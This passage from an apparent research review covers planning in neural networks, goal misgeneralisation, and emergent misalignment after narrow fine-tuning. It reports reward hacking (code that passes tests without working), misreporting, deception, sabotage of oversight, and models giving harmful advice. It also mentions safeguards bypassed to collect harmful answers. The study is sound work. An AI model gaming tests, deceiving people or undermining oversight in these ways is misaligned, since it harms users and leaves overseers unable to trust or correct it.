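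Patching the landing square of White's second move at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average, excluding the first move's landing square and the square altered in the puzzle.

Some of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the later landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test. This is the most persuasive evidence of look-ahead, because these heads seem to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

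Leela might still have memorised the combination of a knight sacrifice on one square and a rook's checkmate on another. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested longer sequences and found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. One attention head responded to the same pattern of landing squares whether it came early or late in the sequence. In positions with two roughly equal first moves, disrupting the follow-up to one often made the other more likely, which is what we would expect if Leela compares them. But some heads mattered mainly when checkmate was near, and others mainly when it was not. Cruz could not determine whether Leela was truly planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

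Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Patching showed that look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. The right move led to a sacrifice in 87% of them, and Leela's final output usually favoured a quiet move. Yet in 97% of them, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move.

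Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the answer. They adjusted the activity at layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, Leela solved about a third of the puzzles in a separate, general set that no layer had previously solved, so the change does more than uncover suppressed answers. Still, a preference that suits most games seems to hide the result of look-ahead in the unusual positions where it is most useful, and someone who knew only that Leela contains a look-ahead mechanism would predict the wrong move in those positions.

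### Sokoban: a plan made of local steps

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied DRC, a type of network that learns the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves do. It is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers several times before each move.

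In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes on the agent's internal activity at each square to predict whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, a short route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the short one was blocked. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent was made to wait for five moves, which gave it time for extra computation.

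Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on these plans by building levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activity along the short route to mean "never", and the activity at the start of the long route to point along that route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. The random vectors were about the same size as the real ones.

| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
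|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The vector at the start of the long route may work partly by directly triggering the next step. But the agent also completed the rest of the route, and its whole decoded plan changed in the examples the researchers show.

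In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out how a similar network builds its plans. It stores them in "path channels", maps with one value for each square. A high value in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Clearing the values in the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%.

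On each pass, small filters extend the paths by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which the same filters carry back along a path until the path disappears. If there are two possible routes for a box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Each of these steps is a narrow local rule, and some have crude biases, such as favouring straight lines. The network repeats these steps to search for a route through a maze that wasn't in its training data.

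The researchers used this understanding to get the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which keeps longer paths stable. This is only one level, and the network needed the adjustment to solve it, but a collection of memorised routes would have no such weights to adjust.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

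Language models write one token at a time, but Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, rather than only when it reaches the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

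When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green". Across 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the word whose features they had added about 70% of the time. The chosen ending therefore shapes the words that lead to it. This is look-ahead in a limited sense, because the experiment doesn't show that Haiku compares complete lines and picks the better one.

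Smaller open models differ in whether their rhyme features are active before the rhyming line begins. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, the feature is also active at the line break after the first line, when a rhyme is still due, but not after the second line. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not at the line break.

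*Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested how this changes with model size by training probes on rhyming couplets and measuring how much better they did at the line break than at the first position after it. In Gemma 3, this advantage rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was clear only in the largest model of each family and indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The paper calls these signals "planning-compatible", which is suitably cautious because the evidence comes from probes.

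Larger models can also rhyme without planning the whole line, so even their good rhymes are weak evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced couplets in models such as Qwen3 14B and found that the larger ones begin the second line with little planning. Features that signal an approaching line ending later direct attention back to an earlier position, and rhyming features then promote a suitable word.

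### Written reasoning

An ordinary language model, unlike the Sokoban network, can't repeat its layers within a pass, so even with shortcuts it has a fixed number of steps for each token. It can take more steps by writing down intermediate results, as with two-hop questions. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 80,000 layers in sequence.

Writing out steps lets a model follow a general procedure even if each step is a heuristic or a memorised fact. To subtract 1,930,068 from 4,812,226, it can write that 16 − 8 is 8 and note the borrow, then write that 11 − 6 is 5, and continue until it reaches the answer, 2,882,158. The procedure works for numbers of any length, as long as the model keeps track of its place and has room to write.

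The weakness of this approach is that errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability p and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance of completing n steps is

pⁿ

With p = 0.99, the model would complete 100 steps 37% of the time. Barman and colleagues' results for written addition roughly follow this formula. If a model got each column right 97.3% of the time, it would correctly add five-digit numbers 87% of the time and 35-digit numbers 38% of the time, close to Qwen3-32B's 90% and 39%. This looks like a general procedure with unreliable steps, not one that stops working at a certain length. But the written steps can't have been the only source of the answers, since they often contained mistakes even when the answer was right.

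Checking its work can make a model much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, catches nine in ten of its mistakes and redoes those steps. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Programming allows many such checks, since an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again.

Current systems can sustain long sequences of this kind. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task they complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR finds that time horizons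 are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

These results show which tasks models can complete, but not how they complete them. An agent could finish a 27-hour task by comparing possible plans, or by applying one familiar method after another until a test passes. The tasks are also mostly about software, where models get plenty of practice and feedback, so a long time horizon doesn't guarantee good planning where mistakes are hard to notice or undo.

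### Whether heuristics are all there is

Some interpretability researchers suspect that language models use only heuristics. On this view, every layer contains many simple rules that feed into later ones, and a network generalises by combining them in ways that did not occur in training. Critics object that any computation fits this description. A computer consists of logic gates that each do something simple, but a list of gates doesn't explain how a chess program works. To make testable predictions, the hypothesis would have to limit how the rules combine, for instance by requiring each rule to depend on only a few others. Its defenders concede that the broad version is hard to refute, but they find it useful because it leads researchers to look for individual rules and the connections between them.

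Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It did unusually well on shifts of 13, which are common online, as we would expect from memorisation. It also tended to do better on small shifts than on larger ones, as if it were moving letters one place at a time and sometimes making a mistake. Two people could agree on these results and still disagree about whether to call this noisy reasoning or a heuristic for "the next letter" that the model can apply only a limited number of times. Both descriptions predict more errors on larger shifts, so the difference matters only if they give different predictions about how far the procedure extends.

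Researchers also disagree about whether relying on heuristics limits what models can do. Those who expect a limit argue that training adjusts a network to do better on individual examples, which favours narrow circuits over a broad understanding of the world. Such a system would try one familiar strategy after another and learn little from its failures, so its progress should eventually level off. The usual reply is that people also rely on habits and a small working memory, yet solve hard problems by taking many steps. METR found that the length of tasks models can complete is growing quickly, which supports this reply but doesn't rule out a limit on problems that no combination of familiar steps can solve.

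Correcting narrow circuits one at a time until none is harmful might not be enough to make a model safe, although some people find the heuristic view reassuring because it would allow this. In the Sokoban network, the filters together find a complete solution that no single filter represents. Someone who checked each filter separately would learn little about where the boxes were going.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) allows for a middle position, in which a network's model of the world explains only part of its behaviour and heuristics explain the rest. Leela is an example, because its preference for safe moves competes with its look-ahead. To predict what such a system will do in a new situation, researchers need to know whether heuristics or look-ahead will determine its choice. One test is to give an agent a familiar task with a single fact changed, so that the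 usual approach leads to a bad result several steps later. An agent that only reacts will start as usual, while one that looks ahead should change its first step. An agent like Leela might work out the better step and still take the usual one.

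## How far trained goals and misbehaviour spread

Looking ahead helps a model reach its goal, but training doesn't always give it the goal its developers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. They trained agents on randomly generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

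### General skill, narrow goal

The levels varied too much for the agents to memorise a sequence of moves, so they had to learn a fairly general way of getting past obstacles. But "go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same reward on every training level, just as counting brackets and checking their nesting gave the same answers on the bracket models' training strings.

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. In a capability failure, the agent does nothing sensible. Goal misgeneralisation can do more damage because the agent uses its skill to reach the wrong outcome.

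To define this precisely, they compare two explanations for the path τ that an agent takes through a new environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The definition compares two probabilities of the agent's path. The first assumes the agent is pursuing some goal R, and is averaged over possible goals. The second assumes the agent is following some fixed policy d that need not serve any goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or policy was beforehand. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is higher on average than the second.

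This definition concerns only behaviour. A CoinRun agent could meet it by representing the end of the level as a destination, or by having a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. There is some evidence against a single stored goal. The part of the agent that chooses moves had learned to go right, but the part that predicts future reward had learned to value a particular location.

Another agent learned a subgoal in place of the goal. It earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

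More varied training can correct a narrow goal. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made CoinRun agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it. Narrow goals were harder to correct in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually widened the area where it could appear. The agents kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large.

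### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

The CoinRun agent learned a goal that was narrower than intended, but language models can learn something much broader than their training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

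The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Another model scores each answer for coherence and how well it fits human values. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the researchers changed the prompts to resemble programming tasks.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its training data the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned on the usual questions, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that adding a flaw nobody requested implies bad intentions, and that the model learned those intentions along with the code.

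In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and found the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

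The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it conveys far less about how to misbehave than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had some representation of general misbehaviour and that the reward only had to strengthen it.

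### A villain the model already knew

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation by comparing GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions, then tested the effect of strengthening or suppressing each one. Ten had especially large effects. The one with the largest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misbehave when strengthened and made the fine-tuned models behave better when suppressed. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Some of the reasoning models wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

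Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the text most associated with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If a model has learned from such stories that people who do one kind of harm often do others, training it to do one kind could make it do others too.

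This still doesn't explain why training strengthens a general tendency when "write insecure code" would fit the examples just as well. Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the general solution with a narrow one, in which a model gives bad advice only in its training domain. They found that the general solution is easier to reach, as measured by its efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). The argument resembles the explanation of grokking in modular addition, where training favours the general circuit because it can produce the same outputs with smaller weights.

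Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a Qwen model on risky financial advice. They found no run that fitted the training examples at least as well as another but behaved clearly better elsewhere. This is only modest support, because they varied the schedule for one model and one dataset, and all the runs may have reached similar solutions.

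### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misbehaviour fades as prompts become less like the training data, whereas a model with a thoroughly evil character should misbehave on all sorts of prompts. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the training examples in the model's activation space before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation.

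The format of the training examples also affected misalignment. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

Li and colleagues also challenge earlier evidence for a single direction of misalignment. Such directions are very similar in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, but in an Olmo model the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of only −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

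They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona, partly because models that had only been told to act evil showed no consistent relationship with distance. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a persona feature could produce the same pattern if it were more active on prompts that resemble the training data. The result is still evidence against the idea that the model has simply swapped one character for another.

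Dubiński and colleagues show how strongly misalignment can depend on a cue in the prompt. They tested models with the usual questions, then again with prompts that shared a feature of the training data, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training | Usual questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
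| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | near 0 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a legitimate purpose | near 0 | 7.1% |

The result in the last row limits what we can conclude from the original control experiment, although GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. Mixing good examples into the training data hid most of the misbehaviour without removing it, but training on good examples afterwards removed nearly all of it.

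In another experiment, the training data were recipes, and only those containing fish were poisonous. A model trained on 20% poisonous recipes answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The narrow cue set off misbehaviour well beyond recipes, which a safety test without that cue would miss.

### Reward hacking in realistic training

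Reward hacking is a more realistic source of misbehaviour than training on insecure code, which few developers would do deliberately. A model reward hacks when it earns a reward without doing the intended task, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in the company's production training environments also became misaligned more broadly.

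Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests. But Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. The safety training had a narrower effect than the reward hacking.

"Inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, worked better. A model that hacks is then no longer breaking a rule. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90%. They think the model learned in pretraining to link cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the prompt breaks this link. The control model that wrote insecure code for a class fits this explanation.

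Inoculation can also turn the training prompt into a cue for misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the same prompt appeared later, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own outputs, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's models learned from their own outputs and wrote out their reasoning, which may help explain why inoculation worked well for them.

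Reward hacking doesn't always spread so far. Wang and colleagues trained a model that hacked real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it wasn't broadly misaligned by their definition, which requires malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts.

### Shared weights behind harmful answers

A model that refuses a harmful request may still be able to answer it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights behind that ability. They collected harmful answers from models whose safeguards they had bypassed, and gave each weight w the score

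I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's loss on those answers. A clearly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answers less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the strongest scores, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers also disabled refusal. Removing weights they found using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so these kinds of harm share part of their mechanism. The models lost little general ability, although they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

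The mechanism that produces harmful answers is also separate from refusal and from recognising harm. The altered models could still identify harmful requests and explain the danger, and removing the weights behind refusal left the ability to give harmful answers intact. Fine-tuning the altered models on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the models had kept the knowledge. Orgad and colleagues showed that the weights behind harmful answers are necessary for producing them, but not that they are sufficient, since a model with only those weights left produces nothing useful.

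They then used the same method on emergent misalignment. Removing a different small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced the spread of misbehaviour, yet the models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data. Models can therefore learn bad advice more narrowly, even if ordinary training doesn't lead them to. Removing weights found using one kind of bad advice usually also reduced the spread from another. However, all three datasets consisted of advice, and Li and colleagues found that models trained on advice resemble one another more than they resemble models trained on code. The shared weights may partly reflect that common format.

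### Attempts to replicate the effect

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment many times, but its size varies widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where half of the training data was ordinary chat, only one of six smaller models showed a clear effect, at 18%.

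Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the broadest comparison, with eight open models and 13 training sets. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, left out questions from the training domain, and measured each change as

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the rate of misbehaviour. If a model's rate of deception rises from 60% to 80%, for example, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has moved halfway to its maximum. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed.

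The results at the two extremes, Ministral and Qwen3.8, are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its misbehaviour may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left much of it unchanged.

Across these models, the original insecure-code data produced a misbehaviour rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the broader test. In 68% of pairs of models with the same rate on the eight questions, at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20. If every dataset simply amplified the same evil persona, we would expect these models to misbehave in more similar ways.

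Claims about how quickly good training reverses the effect are less secure. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with about 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found that 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to do this, and that the model then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model became misaligned again after more bad training. They also found that a sudden change in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier researchers had linked to the start of misalignment, did not reliably track behaviour.

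### Whether good behaviour spreads

Good behaviour can also spread beyond its training examples. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) started with a model trained to be helpful but not safe, and fine-tuned it on only two kinds of safety problem, harassment and illegal activity. The model also became safer on other kinds of problem, including some that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. How far the improvement spread depended on the ethical principles used in training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which training on specific positive traits led to good behaviour across a variety of tests.

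These results don't necessarily show that the models acquired good values, because a model that learned to refuse more often would also score better on many kinds of safety problem.

It is also hard to tell whether good behaviour spreads as readily as bad, because most experiments start with a well-behaved model that has almost no room to improve. Training on correct car advice might improve a model's conduct generally, but a test would not show this if the model already scored close to zero for misalignment. A fair comparison, which none of these studies made, would start with a model that misbehaves about half the time and give it equal amounts of good and bad training from the same narrow domain.

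### Inconsistent failures and stable goals

Misbehaviour that spreads widely may suggest a model with a goal of its own. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that capable models are more likely to fail in inconsistent ways that serve no goal. They gave models the same task many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour, so if a model always picks the same wrong answer, all of its error is bias. Variance measures how much a model's behaviour changes between attempts. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error.

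The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Attempts at the same task were also more incoherent when they ran longer than usual, so the fact that harder tasks take longer doesn't fully explain the rise. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the decline on the hardest questions was less clear.

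In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

These findings are compatible with emergent misalignment because variable behaviour can have a single cause. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a misaligned answer to a question 20% of the time, and each one counts as an error of 1. The total error is 0.2, made up of a bias² of 0.04 (0.2²) and a variance of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8). Variance is 80% of the error, so the model counts as 80% incoherent, even if the same persona feature causes every misaligned answer.

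A shared mechanism can also make a model misbehave in many ways without giving it a stable goal that it pursues from one conversation to the next. Suggesting a bank robbery, praising Nazis and giving bad medical advice all fit the character of a villain, but they don't advance a common goal.

The two lines of research also study different kinds of training. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined right answers, and they believe training had rewarded roughly what its designers wanted. They expect bias to dominate in capable models when training rewards the wrong thing, as in reward hacking. CoinRun is similar because the reward was correct, but the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so going for either one earned the reward. Hägele and colleagues also tested models from 2025, and agents can now complete much longer tasks, so the balance between bias and variance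 may have changed.

Whether a model's mistakes are scattered or consistent affects which remedies work. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts at each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, but bias stayed the same. Averaging would therefore help with a model that makes scattered mistakes, but not with the CoinRun agent, which would end at the same wall on nearly every attempt.
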